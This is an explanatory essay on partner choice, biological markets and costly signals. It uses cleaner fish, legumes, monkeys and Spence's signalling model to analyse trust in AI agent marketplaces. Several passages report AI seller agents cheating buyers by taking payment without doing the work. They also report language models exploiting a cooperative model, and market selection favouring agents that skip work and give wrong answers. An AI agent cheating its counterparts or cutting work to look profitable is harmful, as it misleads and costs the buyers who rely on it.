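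If a replacement takes a tenth of a round to find, an agent gains by leaving the partner that brings in 6 whenever more than a quarter of a round remains. Quick search therefore encourages honest agents to raise their standards, but it also encourages cheaters to move on. Which effect is stronger depends on how well a chooser can judge a stranger. In McNamara's model, individuals can see that a partner is making little effort and leave it, and no partner can take a large sum and vanish. In an agent market, a cheater can do that in the first deal.

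### Why choice needs cheaters

Being choosy is pointless if all partners are equally good. The more effectively choosers reward good partners, the fewer bad ones remain, and the less there is to gain from choosing. If choosing takes time or effort, agents that do not choose will then do better than those that do, and cheaters can return.

*Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* (Foster and Kokko, 2006) models this process with a host, such as a plant, and the many strains of bacteria living in its roots. Hosts vary in how much they help the bacteria and in how strongly they favour the more helpful strains, and bacteria vary in how much they help the host. Choosing between strains uses some of the host's energy and also harms the bacteria somewhat, which reduces the help the host receives.

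At first, both choice and cooperation evolved in the simulations. Once the helpful strains took over, choosing reduced hosts' fitness without any benefit, so hosts stopped choosing. Cooperation then collapsed, first among the bacteria and then among the hosts. This can happen even when choosing reduces fitness only slightly. In one such run, the reduction never exceeded 5%, and it was below 2% when bacterial cooperation disappeared.

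A steady supply of worse partners prevented the collapse. In each generation, Foster and Kokko replaced a small share of the bacteria with immigrants from a more varied source population. With one immigrant in 100,000, cooperation still collapsed. With one in 10,000, it rose and fell in cycles, and with one in 100 it was stable. Random mutation towards less helpful behaviour also kept cooperation stable. Foster and Kokko compare this to an old puzzle about mate choice. If all females prefer the same males, the differences between males should disappear, leaving females no reason to choose. They suggest that the cheaters found in many natural partnerships, including root bacteria that provide no nitrogen, keep choice worthwhile and so help to sustain cooperation.

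The same reasoning applies to a buyer that checks new sellers. Suppose a perfect check costs 1 and saves the buyer from losing 50 to a cheater. It pays for itself only if more than one seller in 50 cheats. Below that share, buyers that skip the check do better, and cheaters gain customers until checking pays for itself again. The share of cheaters would stay around 2%, and halving the cost of a check would halve it. This calculation assumes that buyers consider only their own costs. Such buyers will check too little, because refusing a cheater also benefits other buyers, as it did when Opus turned down hoagoa-hub.

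Open agent marketplaces are unlikely to run out of cheaters, because anyone can add one. The greater risk is that buyers stop checking when cheating is rare. Graser and colleagues found that this can happen even if checking is free. When everyone cooperates, a strategy that has lost the ability to punish earns as much as any other and can spread by chance. Once it is common, cheaters can exploit it. An agent developer could create the same weakness by removing a seemingly useless check to save time.

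### Learning agents and partner selection

The models above rely on inheritance, in which successful strategies leave more copies. Many AI systems instead learn by adjusting their behaviour according to the rewards it brings. Earlier simulations had shown that partner selection can lead such learners to cooperate, but not why or under what conditions. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) provided a proof in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*.

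In their model, each agent has a probability of cooperating. It plays several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely, a method called policy gradient. A partner that cooperates adds b to an agent's payoff, and defecting always adds c, which is smaller. Under out-for-tat, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Otherwise the agent draws a new partner at random. For two rounds, cooperation increases if

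b × Var − 2c > 0

where Var is the variance of the probability of cooperating across the population, a measure of how much agents differ. The term 2c is the gain an agent gives up by cooperating in both rounds. The other term is the value of the better partner it can expect in the second round if it cooperates in the first.

Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so a random partner cooperates 50% of the time on average. If an agent defects in round one, it gets a new random partner, with an average rate of 50%. If it cooperates, half the time its partner also cooperates and stays. That partner is probably one of the 90% cooperators, and its expected rate is 82%. The other half of the time, the agent draws a new partner at 50%. An agent that cooperates in round one therefore has a second-round partner with an average rate of 66%, which is 16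 percentage points higher than if it had defected. This gain equals the variance in cooperation rates, 0.16, so cooperation increases if b is more than 12.5 times c. If all agents cooperated half the time, the variance would be zero, a partner that had cooperated would be no better than a new one, and cooperation would decline.

The variance cannot exceed a quarter, so with two rounds b must be more than eight times c. That is a much weaker temptation than in the earlier examples, where cheating earns five times as much as honesty. Longer partnerships relax the requirement. Russell and colleagues also proved that the average learning process leads to universal defection if every pair stays together, or every pair separates, regardless of how the partners behaved, so the decision to stay has to depend on that behaviour.

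The opposite of out-for-tat, in which a pair stays together only if both defected, works just as well over two rounds. It keeps defectors paired with each other, while agents that cooperate get a new partner. A marketplace could in principle use the same idea by matching suspected cheaters with each other.

Cooperation does not take over completely under either rule. In simulations of 1,000 agents, the population split into a group that nearly always cooperated and a group that nearly always defected. The starting variance was 0.05, slightly less than the 0.067 the formula requires for these payoffs. Chance differences in what agents learn probably made up the shortfall. Russell and colleagues showed that such noise can create variety even among agents that start out identical, if they learn in large enough steps.

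The proof covers agents much simpler than language models. It also assumes that the matching rule is already in place and that replacement partners come from the whole population. In a market where honest agents stay paired, the available partners are worse than the population as a whole, so leaving brings less benefit than the formula implies. The requirement for variety matters most in markets where many agents run on the same model. If they all behave alike, a good experience with one partner gives an agent no reason to prefer that partner to another.

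### Selection on AI agents themselves

Customers and companies also select among AI agents by dropping some and copying others. Which agents spread depends on the results they reward. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets show how strong this effect can be. New agents there started with altered copies of profitable agents' system prompts (their standing instructions). The model that rewrote these prompts had no information about what had made them profitable.

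In the market where accuracy rose to 94%, each answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each wrong one was fined 500, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make money. In the market where accuracy fell to 10%, each answer earned 100 and each token of output, a word or part of a word, cost 1. Right answers carried no penalty, but working out the arithmetic took text, and only agents that used fewer than 100 tokens per answer made money. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, so in the final round the average agent was still losing money and still under pressure to write less.

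Selection favoured different instructions in the two markets. In the market that charged for text, successful agents had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In the other market, they had instructions to work step by step and check their calculations. In eight of the ten runs that charged for text, every surviving prompt descended from a single original prompt.

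Rewriting prompts could have changed the agents even without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this could be chance. The market that charged for text produced bad answers even though the rewriting, if anything, tended to improve them.

These agents did not trade with each other, and no buyer could inspect an answer and leave. But a market in which buyers choose sellers on price and rarely check the work would reward the same traits. The freedom to leave favours honest agents only if buyers leave because of bad work, since leaving because of high prices favours agents that skip the work.

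In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar kind of selection to whole models. They had six language models play four games in which individual and collective interests conflict, including the prisoner's dilemma, under various rules. They then used replicator dynamics to calculate what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. The calculation starts with equal shares of each model and increases the shares of those that earn more than average. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

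| Rule added to the game | Equal shares of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each agent's actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| New partner each round, with a record of its past play | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| The same, with records of its earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |

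Without any added rule, selection eliminated what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The others exploited it, and its share shrank. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection instead removed the models that cooperated poorly. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate the effect of selection for the two versions with records, because partners changed throughout and the method needs a payoff for each fixed combination of models.

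None of these versions let an agent refuse or leave a partner. In repeated play, agents had only partner control, meaning they could respond to a defection only by defecting in later rounds. In the versions with records, agents could see a stranger's history but had to play with that stranger anyway. This may help explain the low scores, although the models also handled the records poorly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Other simulations suggest that information is of limited use without partner choice. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, cooperation fell dramatically as agents lost the freedom to choose whom they worked with.

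The near-perfect scores after selection also come from a contest among six models, in which each model's share could grow or shrink but no new strategy could appear. In Graser and colleagues' simulations, where mutation kept producing new strategies, every cooperative arrangement eventually gave way to another. An open marketplace is more like those simulations, because a developer can add an agent designed to exploit whatever the current agents have learned to trust.

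## Biological markets and the terms of exchange

An agent that is free to leave can often get better terms without leaving, because its partner has to compete with its other options. In two papers in the mid-1990s, the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein turned this idea into a theory of cooperation called biological market theory. Plants, fish and monkeys cannot make enforceable contracts, so trade between them lasts only if cheating brings no advantage. In *Biological trade and markets*, Hammerstein and Noë (2016) argue that partner choice often removes that advantage. In their example, a buyer and a farmer would both benefit from a sale of cherries, but the buyer still walks away if another farmer offers a better deal.

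A biological market has two classes of trader, each supplying something the other needs. Plants, for example, give carbon to the fungi on their roots and receive phosphorus. Bshary and Noë explain in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* that the theory assumes both sides benefit from the trade but disagree about the exchange rate. Members of one class compete for partners in the other, and every trader prefers the partner that offers the best rate. If one class becomes scarce, its members can therefore demand more.

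### How a better offer replaces punishment

In the earlier examples, an honest seller charges 50 for a job worth 60, so the buyer gains 10. Suppose a second seller charges the same but puts in less effort and delivers work worth only 54. A buyer that can compare the two sellers will gain 6 more by switching to the honest one, and the second seller loses an order although nobody set out to punish it. Punishment usually requires the punisher to give something up. A fish that chases a bad cleaner, for example, also ends its own cleaning session.

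A careless seller can keep its customers if switching costs them more than 6. If it has no competitors, its work only has to be worth slightly more than 50. The quality a buyer receives therefore depends on its best alternative as well as on its current partner.

Competition between sellers can also weaken the deterrent against cheating. If honest sellers are plentiful, they undercut each other until the price approaches their cost of 40. Each future order then earns a seller very little, so it loses little if a cheated buyer leaves. The table compares an honest seller, which earns the price minus 40 on every trade, with a cheater that collects the price once and loses the buyer.

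| Price | Honest profit per trade | Trades with one buyer before honesty earns as much as cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 41 |
| 45 | 5 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 55 | 15 | 3.7 |
| 59 | 19 | 3.1 |

Competition is thus better at disciplining sellers that give slightly less than at stopping sellers that take the money and disappear. The early theory did not cover theft. Hammerstein and Noë first assumed that traders could not take goods by force, which kept the models simple, but they now want to include parasitic strategies.

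A chooser can also look for partners that lack the means to cheat. In the lazuli bunting, a North American songbird, older males let some yearling males settle beside them, and the older males then father some of the chicks in the yearlings' nests. They accept only the dullest-feathered yearlings, which are unlikely to attract the older males' own mates. Bshary and Noë point out that a yearling cannot grow brighter feathers mid-season, so it cannot change its strategy once it has moved in.

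### Cleaner fish and their clients

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off other reef fish, called clients, in 800 to 3,000 encounters a day, but it prefers the mucus that protects their skin. Clients usually jolt when a cleaner bites off mucus, so researchers use jolts as a measure of cheating. Some clients, called visitors, can reach several cleaners, while residents can reach only one. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* reports that visitors typically swim off after a bite, while residents typically chase the cleaner.

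Cleaners serve visitors before residents. This might be only because visitors offer more food, since they are usually larger and may carry more parasites. Bshary and Grutter, in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force* (2002), ruled this out by offering 12 cleaners two plastic plates with equal amounts of prawn. The experimenters withdrew the plate imitating a visitor if the cleaner began eating from the other one, but left the plate imitating a resident until the cleaner had eaten from it. A cleaner therefore got both meals only if it started with the visitor plate.

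In the first five trials, the cleaners showed no clear preference. In the next five, 10 of the 12 usually chose the visitor plate first. The experimenters then swapped the plates' roles, and 11 of the 12 had adjusted by the second set of five trials. This shows that cleaners can learn to give priority to a client that would otherwise leave, but not that they bite such a client less.

Adam (2010), in *Competition encourages cooperation*, tested both effects within a single species, the ornate butterflyfish, whose pairs defend territories in a lagoon in French Polynesia. Eleven pairs had one cleaning station in their territory, and 13 had at least two. Cleaners gave priority to fish with a choice of station but did not cheat them less often. Fish with a choice frequently chased cleaners that bit them, even though they could have gone to another station.

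Comparisons between species support the same conclusion. According to Bshary and Noë, residents jolt no more often than visitors after adjustment for body size. A cleaner behaves well the next time it meets a resident that has chased it, so punishment seems to make up for the resident's lack of choice. Predatory clients, which could eat the cleaner, receive excellent service whether or not they have alternatives. When cleaners feed on a slow-swimming pufferfish that cannot easily get away, they seem to eat almost nothing but mucus. The evidence that choice gets clients faster service is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects them from cheating.

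The theory also predicts that cleaners will cheat more if they become scarce. But when researchers removed almost half of the cleaners from a reef, the remaining ones did not cheat more, as measured by client jolts. They did not clean more either, so clients received less cleaning, and those at the affected stations showed signs of anaemia.

Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*. When cleaners are scarce, each has more clients and is probably less hungry. A full cleaner gains less from a bite of mucus but still risks losing the client. In field observations of 17 resident species, clients jolted less if the cleaner had just served at least three visitors in a row. In three laboratory experiments with live clients, well-fed cleaners also cheated less overall. Experiments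 with food on plates gave mixed results, and well-fed cleaners cheated more when the honest option was especially unappetising. A software seller does not become full, which is one reason to expect agent markets to behave differently.

### A second food provider for vervet monkeys

Competition affected the terms of exchange more clearly among vervet monkeys. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* describes how Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues trained low-ranking females to open containers holding enough rich food for the whole group. A trained female would not open the container while any higher-ranking monkey was within about 10 metres, so the others could not force her to provide the food.

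Group members groomed the provider in return. Hammerstein and Noë report that she received the most grooming while she was the only provider, and significantly less after the experimenters created a second one. She was still providing the same service, but received less for it because she had a competitor. The experiment shows that monkeys respond to supply and demand, but it does not test whether competition prevents cheating, because neither provider could take the grooming and withhold the food unnoticed.

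The terms of exchange may also adjust slowly. Hammerstein and Noë argue that most primates do not keep exact track of what they give and receive. Each encounter slightly shifts the animals' attitudes to each other, so one bad exchange rarely ends a relationship. Experimenters make large changes in supply partly so that they can see a response before the study ends.

### Plants that compare their suppliers

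Soybeans, peas and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root growths called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds. A plant usually hosts several strains, so a strain that supplies no nitrogen could live off a plant that the others keep healthy.

In *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues made a normally helpful strain unable to cooperate by replacing the air around it with argon and oxygen. The soybeans penalised these bacteria in experiments on whole plants, half root systems and single nodules. Because the strain was normally helpful, the plants must have been responding to what the bacteria delivered rather than to some mark of a bad strain.

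Pea plants compare the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) used three strains that differed only in how much nitrogen they supplied: a normal one, one that supplied about 30% as much, and one that supplied none. Each plant received two of the three. After four weeks, nodules of the 30% strain held fewer working bacteria if the plant also had the normal strain than if it had the one that supplied none. The bacteria in them that could still reproduce were also smaller, a sign of starvation. The plants treated the same strain worse when they had a better supplier, as biological market theory predicts.

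The plant cannot make this comparison before it lets the bacteria in. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* explains that the bacteria begin to supply nitrogen only long after infection. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* found that peas could not tell working strains from useless ones as they entered. Peas have to admit a strain first, then reduce their support for it if other strains turn out to supply more nitrogen.

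A useless strain can sometimes escape detection by sharing a nodule with a good one. Underwood and colleagues examined 21 such nodules and found that the plant treated both strains alike. It gave the whole nodule more support than one containing only the useless strain but less than one containing only the good strain, so the good bacteria got less than they would have alone. The useless strain also had more bacteria capable of reproducing than the good strain beside it. A buyer that judges a team of agents only by its joint output would have the same problem telling good agents from useless ones.

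Plants and their root fungi can compare partners, because each typically has several. Hammerstein and Noë cite several studies in which partners that supplied more also received more. They also describe a model by Wyatt and colleagues in which each trader divides what it gives in proportion to what each partner supplies. In the model, a fungus that provides 60% of a plant's phosphorus receives 60% of the carbon the plant trades away, so every fungus receives the same amount of carbon per unit of phosphorus.

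The number of competitors matters a great deal under this rule. Suppose a plant trades a fixed amount of carbon to its fungi, which initially supply equal amounts of phosphorus, and one fungus then halves its supply.

| Fungi supplying the plant | Carbon income lost by the fungus that halves its supply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 47% |

A lone supplier loses nothing by giving less, but when one of many suppliers gives less, what it receives falls by almost the same proportion. In Wyatt's model, trade likewise survives only if each trader has enough competitors in its own class. When Hammerstein and Noë wrote their review, nobody had established whether real plants and fungi reward their partners in exact proportion to what each supplies. Fungi may also be able to get more in exchange for their nitrogen, since Bshary and Noë cite evidence that fungi store it where plants cannot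 reach it.

### Choice, punishment or a response to damage

Biologists disagree about what hosts are doing when they cut support to a bad partner. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes partner selection, in which a plant favours some strains when forming nodules, from sanctions, in which it discriminates between existing nodules. The paper calls the evidence for active penalties "less clear". A third explanation, partner fidelity feedback, does not require the host to have any special defence against cheaters. A partner that harms its host suffers automatically because the damaged host, or the damaged part of it, has less to give.

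The yucca plant shows why it is hard to tell whether a response that penalises cheaters evolved as punishment. Yucca moths pollinate the plant's flowers but also lay eggs in them, and the larvae eat the seeds. The plant drops flowers that contain too many eggs, which kills the brood. Hammerstein and Noë doubt that this response first evolved as a punishment, because the first plants to drop such flowers would not have benefited from the effect on later generations of moths. Yuccas more likely had a general mechanism for abandoning damaged flowers, which happened to penalise moths that laid too many eggs. Some theorists extend this explanation to legumes.

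The pea experiment rules out the simplest version, in which a plant abandons any nodule that falls below a fixed standard. But a plant that sends its resources wherever they bring the best return would also favour the better strain, even if its response did not evolve to deter cheaters. The bad partner loses support under either explanation, so the two differ more in what they imply about new forms of cheating. A general response to poor returns works only if the host can detect the loss, and it may also penalise honest partners nearby.

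It is also uncertain how common real cheaters are. A cheater in the strict sense harms its partner and does better than a cooperator as a result. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* notes that legumes often encounter bacteria that form nodules but fix little or no nitrogen. Such bacteria may be a poor match for the plant and gain nothing from their failure. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes an experiment with barrel medick, a clover-like plant, in which strains that helped the plant more were also more successful at forming nodules. Cheating would therefore have brought those bacteria no advantage at that stage.

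Kiers and colleagues' soybean experiment does not settle the question, because it measured the penalty for failing to cooperate but not the gain. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* points out that bacteria deprived of nitrogen gas may not gain as much as a strain that naturally does less work. Underwood and colleagues' peas provide some evidence of a gain, because the useless strain had more bacteria capable of reproducing per nodule after four weeks. But in earlier work with peas, numbers in penalised nodules had collapsed by eight weeks.

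Noë and Bshary disagree even about whether a cleaner fish cheats when it takes a bite of its client's mucus. Bshary calls this cheating because it benefits the cleaner and harms the client. Noë regards it as part of the terms of exchange if the cleaner would otherwise refuse the job and the client still benefits overall. A seller agent that does mediocre work at a low price raises the same question. It is cheating only if it conceals the quality, but a buyer that can compare offers does not have to decide, because it can leave for a better deal whether the seller is dishonest, incompetent or merely expensive.

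### Ability and willingness to share

Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, tested whether people prefer a generous partner with little to give or a partner who has plenty but shares little of it. They recruited 788 people online. Some received either $2.50 or $0.50 and had to give another participant half or a fifth of it. Others saw two of these decisions and chose one of the two people as the partner who would share money with them in a second round.

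The main comparison was between a rich person who had given a fifth ($0.50) and a poor person who had given half ($0.25). Choosers knew there was either a 10% or a 50% chance that rich and poor would swap incomes before the second round. The table shows what each partner would give on average if they kept giving the same share.

| Chance of a swap | Expected from rich, stingy partner | Expected from poor, fair partner | Chose rich, stingy | Chose poor, fair | No preference |
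|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.46 | $0.35 | 37% | 49% | 13% |
| 50% | $0.30 | $0.75 | 12% | 74% | 14% |

The fair partner is the more profitable choice once the chance of a swap exceeds about 18%. When incomes were unstable, most choosers picked the fair partner, who was also the more profitable one. When incomes were fairly stable, more choosers still picked the fair partner than the rich one, at an expected cost of 11 cents. That difference could be due to chance, but choosers who cared only about money would all have picked the rich partner. Raihani and Barclay suggest that some were paying to punish stinginess, since they did not know that a rejected partner would play again anyway.

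Choosers were right to treat fairness as a stable trait, because 268 of the 298 people who gave money gave the same share in both rounds. Fairness may not be stable in AI agents. An agent's ability can change overnight if its provider replaces the model, as Mittal pointed out, which is a reason to put more weight on willingness. But a provider can rewrite an agent's instructions just as quickly, so willingness may be no more stable than ability.

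### Which conditions hold in agent marketplaces

To discipline sellers, buyers must first be able to compare their offers. In agent marketplaces, buyers can compare prices because many sellers charge in dollar-backed tokens, but they can hardly compare quality, which has no field in the protocols Mittal compared. Comparing prices alone favours sellers that skip the work. A buyer could instead trade with several sellers and then drop the worst, as a legume does with its bacteria and a squid does with the luminous bacteria it houses. Agents can do this cheaply if the jobs are small and similar.

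Buyers also have to be able to judge quality soon enough to act on it. Males of one fruit fly species add a toxic protein to their seminal fluid that shortens their mates' lives, and Hammerstein and Noë note that females could favour less harmful males only if they could test for it before mating. Pea plants also discover quality late, but they provide support gradually and can reduce it when they receive too little nitrogen. Similarly, an agent that pays for each web request can stop after one bad answer, provided it can recognise that the answer is bad. A buyer can check a data sheet at once, but errors in a contract summary may emerge only in a dispute years after the seller has been paid.

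Software most changes the condition that good partners have limited capacity. A cleaner fish can serve only one client at a time, so a good one is worth competing for. A good seller agent can run more copies of itself as long as it can pay for the computing power. If buyers can recognise it, it can serve nearly all of them and leave few customers for cheaters. But its rivals can also expand, perhaps using the same model, and push the price towards cost. At a price of 41, an honest seller needs 41 trades with a buyer to earn what a cheater takes in one. Sellers with exclusive data or scarce hardware face less of this competition, so their future business is worth more to them.

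Finally, a buyer needs more than one supplier. Two automated factories had produced most of the listings that Ling and colleagues examined, although agent catalogues appear to offer thousands of suppliers. Sellers that look independent may have the same owner, in which case a buyer that switches between them still has the same supplier. In the example above, an owner that controls every visible option can charge 50 for work worth barely more than that.

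## Costly signals of honesty

Buyers can reward good sellers only if they can tell which ones are good. When they cannot, an honest seller has a reason to prove its honesty, but claiming to be honest is not evidence, because a cheater can make the same claim. A costly signal is an act that is worth its cost to an honest agent but not to a cheater, so buyers can treat it as evidence of honesty even if it has nothing to do with the work.

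### When a signal separates sellers

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who learn how productive applicants are only after hiring them, and so must choose based on what they can see beforehand. Applicants cannot change some of these visible attributes, such as age, but they can get an education at a cost. Spence uses "signal" only for attributes that applicants can change.

In his example, members of one group produce 1 each and members of another produce 2. Education makes nobody more productive, and reaching level y costs a member of the first group y and a member of the second y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* then raises an applicant's pay by 1, which exceeds the cost for the less productive group only if y* is less than 1, and for the more productive group only if y* is less than 2. Any y*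 between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and employers find that the workers who reached y* produce 2 and the others produce 1, as they had assumed.

Spence concluded that a signal cannot distinguish applicants unless the more productive ones find it cheaper. That follows in his example because both groups gain equally from higher pay. In trade between agents the gains can differ as well. If a seller that does not signal gets no business, a signal separates the two kinds of seller when

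honest agent's gain − honest agent's cost > 0 > cheater's gain − cheater's cost

A cheater may decline to signal because the signal costs it more or because it gains less from being trusted.

### Signals that cost a cheater more

A difference in cost usually comes from a difference in ability. Suppose a buyer asks each newcomer for an unpaid sample job that costs an honest seller 40, as in the earlier examples. A cheater that cannot do the work can buy it from an honest seller for 50 and pass it off as its own, so the sample costs the cheater only 10 more. If both expect the same gain from passing, the sample separates them only when that gain is between 40 and 50. Such a test becomes less informative as it gets easier for agents to hire each other.

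Even a test that nobody can outsource measures ability, not honesty. A cheater with a capable model can do the sample for 40, like anyone else. Spence similarly notes that education can be a signal for some kinds of work and not for others, because its cost may correlate with one ability and not another. Differences in cost can help with hidden quality but do little about hidden action.

### Signals that bring a cheater less

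Trust is worth more to an agent that plans to keep trading. Suppose an honest seller expects twenty trades with a buyer, worth 200 in total, while a cheater can take 50 once. If each has to spend 60 to be trusted, the honest seller keeps 140 and the cheater loses 10. Any amount between 50 and 200 would deter the cheater and still leave the honest seller a profit. This spending, which economists call burning money, can go toward anything as long as buyers can see that the money is gone.

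The signal fails if one identity can cheat several partners. With five victims, a cheater collects 250 and keeps 190 after paying 60, which is more than the honest seller keeps. Burned money has the same limit as an entry fee. If an honest seller expects T trades and a cheater exploits n partners, a single payment F separates them only when

n × g < F < T × h

With the figures used here, T has to be more than five times n.

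Requiring sellers to pay for the signal with each new buyer, instead of once per identity, can again separate honest sellers from cheaters. A cheater with five victims then pays 300 to earn 250. An honest seller still pays only 60 if it trades with a single buyer, but it pays 1,200 to earn 200 if it works once for each of twenty buyers. Paying per buyer therefore suits long relationships but doesn't work for one-off jobs.

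Burning money also gives a seller no reason to stay honest afterwards. A seller that behaves well for nineteen trades and cheats on the twentieth earns 240, instead of the 200 it would earn by staying honest, and the 60 it burned at the start is gone either way. The buyer still comes out 140 ahead, having gained 10 on each of the nineteen trades and lost 50 on the last. A deposit discourages cheating because only a seller that cheats loses it.

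Signals can also be very wasteful. In Spence's example, a higher y* costs the productive group more and gives employers no extra information, yet every value between 1 and 2 is stable. If nobody signalled, and a share q of applicants belonged to the less productive group, everyone would earn 2 − q. With y* at 1.5, productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education, so they gain from signalling only if q is more than three quarters. The less productive workers always lose. Honest sellers can also lose from signalling. If fewer than one seller in six cheats, buyers will pay 50 without any signal, so a custom of burning 60 makes honest sellers pay for trust they already had.

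### Zahavi's handicap principle

The biologist Amotz Zahavi applied a similar idea to animals in 1975. He argued that ornaments such as the peacock's train spread because they are a handicap. A male that can survive with one must be in good condition, so the display is reliable. Darwin had supposed that such ornaments spread because they attract females, despite the danger they seem to pose to their owners. Zahavi later extended his argument to all animal signals and called it the handicap principle.

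Early critics doubted that the handicap principle worked. One objection was that sons would inherit the handicap along with any good genes. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how opinion changed. They distinguish Zahavi's original claim from his 1977 claim that males adjust the size of their display to their condition.

The turning point was Grafen's *Biological signals as handicaps* (1990). In Grafen's model, females see a male's display but not his quality, and the same display reduces a low-quality male's chance of survival more than a high-quality male's. Each male's fitness is his chance of survival multiplied by his success in mating. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, plot a version in which each extra unit of display multiplies a male's chance of survival by his quality, a number between 0 and 1, so a male of quality 0.7 keeps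 70% of his previous chance and a male of quality 0.5 keeps half. Better males therefore display more, and females can infer quality from the display. Grafen proved that a stable outcome of this kind exists under fairly general conditions and concluded that Zahavi had been right. John Maynard Smith, a leading sceptic, publicly apologised to Zahavi.

Penn and Számadó reply that the model supports Zahavi's 1977 idea and not the handicap principle. In the model, males put as much into display as brings the best return, so they waste nothing, and the condition that keeps them honest is nearly identical to Spence's. Grafen also assumed that the worst males' signals have no cost. Without that assumption, the equations do not require honest males to bear any cost.

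### Why an honest signal can be free

A signal stays honest if lying would cost more than it gains, even if honest signalling costs nothing. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, illustrate this with a toy model in which an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality. They also proved that, with a less drastic penalty, the cost to honest signallers can be as close to zero as one likes, provided that the cost of exaggerating rises steeply enough.

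House sparrows seem to come close to signaling honestly at no cost. A male's black throat patch indicates how well he fights, and it takes almost nothing to grow. A rival can test the signal by coming closer or starting a fight, and other sparrows attack males whose patches exaggerate. A peahen can't test a peacock's genes this way, because their quality shows only later, in the offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict cost-free signals where both sides want the same thing or the receiver can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. By that reasoning, a seller of share prices needs no costly signal if the buyer can check the figures and refuse to pay for wrong ones. A seller of contract summaries is more likely to need one, because the buyer can't readily judge a summary's quality at the time of sale.

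Penalties imposed by others can harm honest signallers, because receivers react to what they think was signalled. Sparrows that misread each other's patches, for example, would get into needless fights even if every patch were honest. Steeper penalties make such misunderstandings more harmful.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point more generally. In their model, a signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of something the receiver controls, such as food. The receiver does best by giving ẑ, an amount that depends on q. Asking for more brings a benefit but also has side effects, such as a greater risk from predators. For requests near ẑ, the signaller's total fitness is approximately

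B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)²

B(ẑ) is the benefit of receiving ẑ, and D(q) is what an honest signaller gains or loses from the signal itself. The last term determines how quickly fitness drops when the signaller asks for more or less than ẑ. If ε is positive, the honest request is best. D(q) is the same for every request, so it doesn't affect which is best, and it can be a loss, zero or a gain. When survival and reproduction multiply, as in Grafen's model, these terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be harmless or beneficial.

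The proof covers only whether an honest outcome would last, not whether a population would reach one, and dishonest outcomes may be stable too. In a market, D(q) also matters in a way the formula leaves out, because an honest seller will stay away if signalling costs more than the trade is worth.

Observations of animals give the handicap principle little support. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which peacocks' trains did not hinder their movement, and males with longer trains took off faster than others. They also cite evidence that chicks' begging calls take less energy than biologists had assumed. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment with people that compared the handicap principle with the trade-off explanation, and the results supported trade-offs.

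Számadó is an author of all these critiques, though other theorists reached similar conclusions from the 1990s on. Part of the dispute is about words, since some defenders of "costly signalling" already use the term for signals that would be costly only to fake. Both camps can accept the inequality at the start of this section, which requires that a cheater not gain on balance from signalling but allows an honest agent to signal at no cost. Repeated dealings are one source of a penalty for faking. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which low-cost signals evolve between individuals with opposed interests, as long as they keep meeting.

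The source of the penalty also affects how long a signal lasts. If honesty depends on the resources needed to produce a signal, every sender gains by finding a way to produce it with fewer resources, and Lachmann and colleagues expect that a series of such discoveries could destroy the signal. Senders have less control over a penalty that receivers impose.

### How AI cheapened written applications

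Language models are a discovery of this kind for anyone whose signal is a piece of writing. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants named a price and wrote a short proposal. They had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, giving double weight to signs that the applicant had read and understood the job post. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

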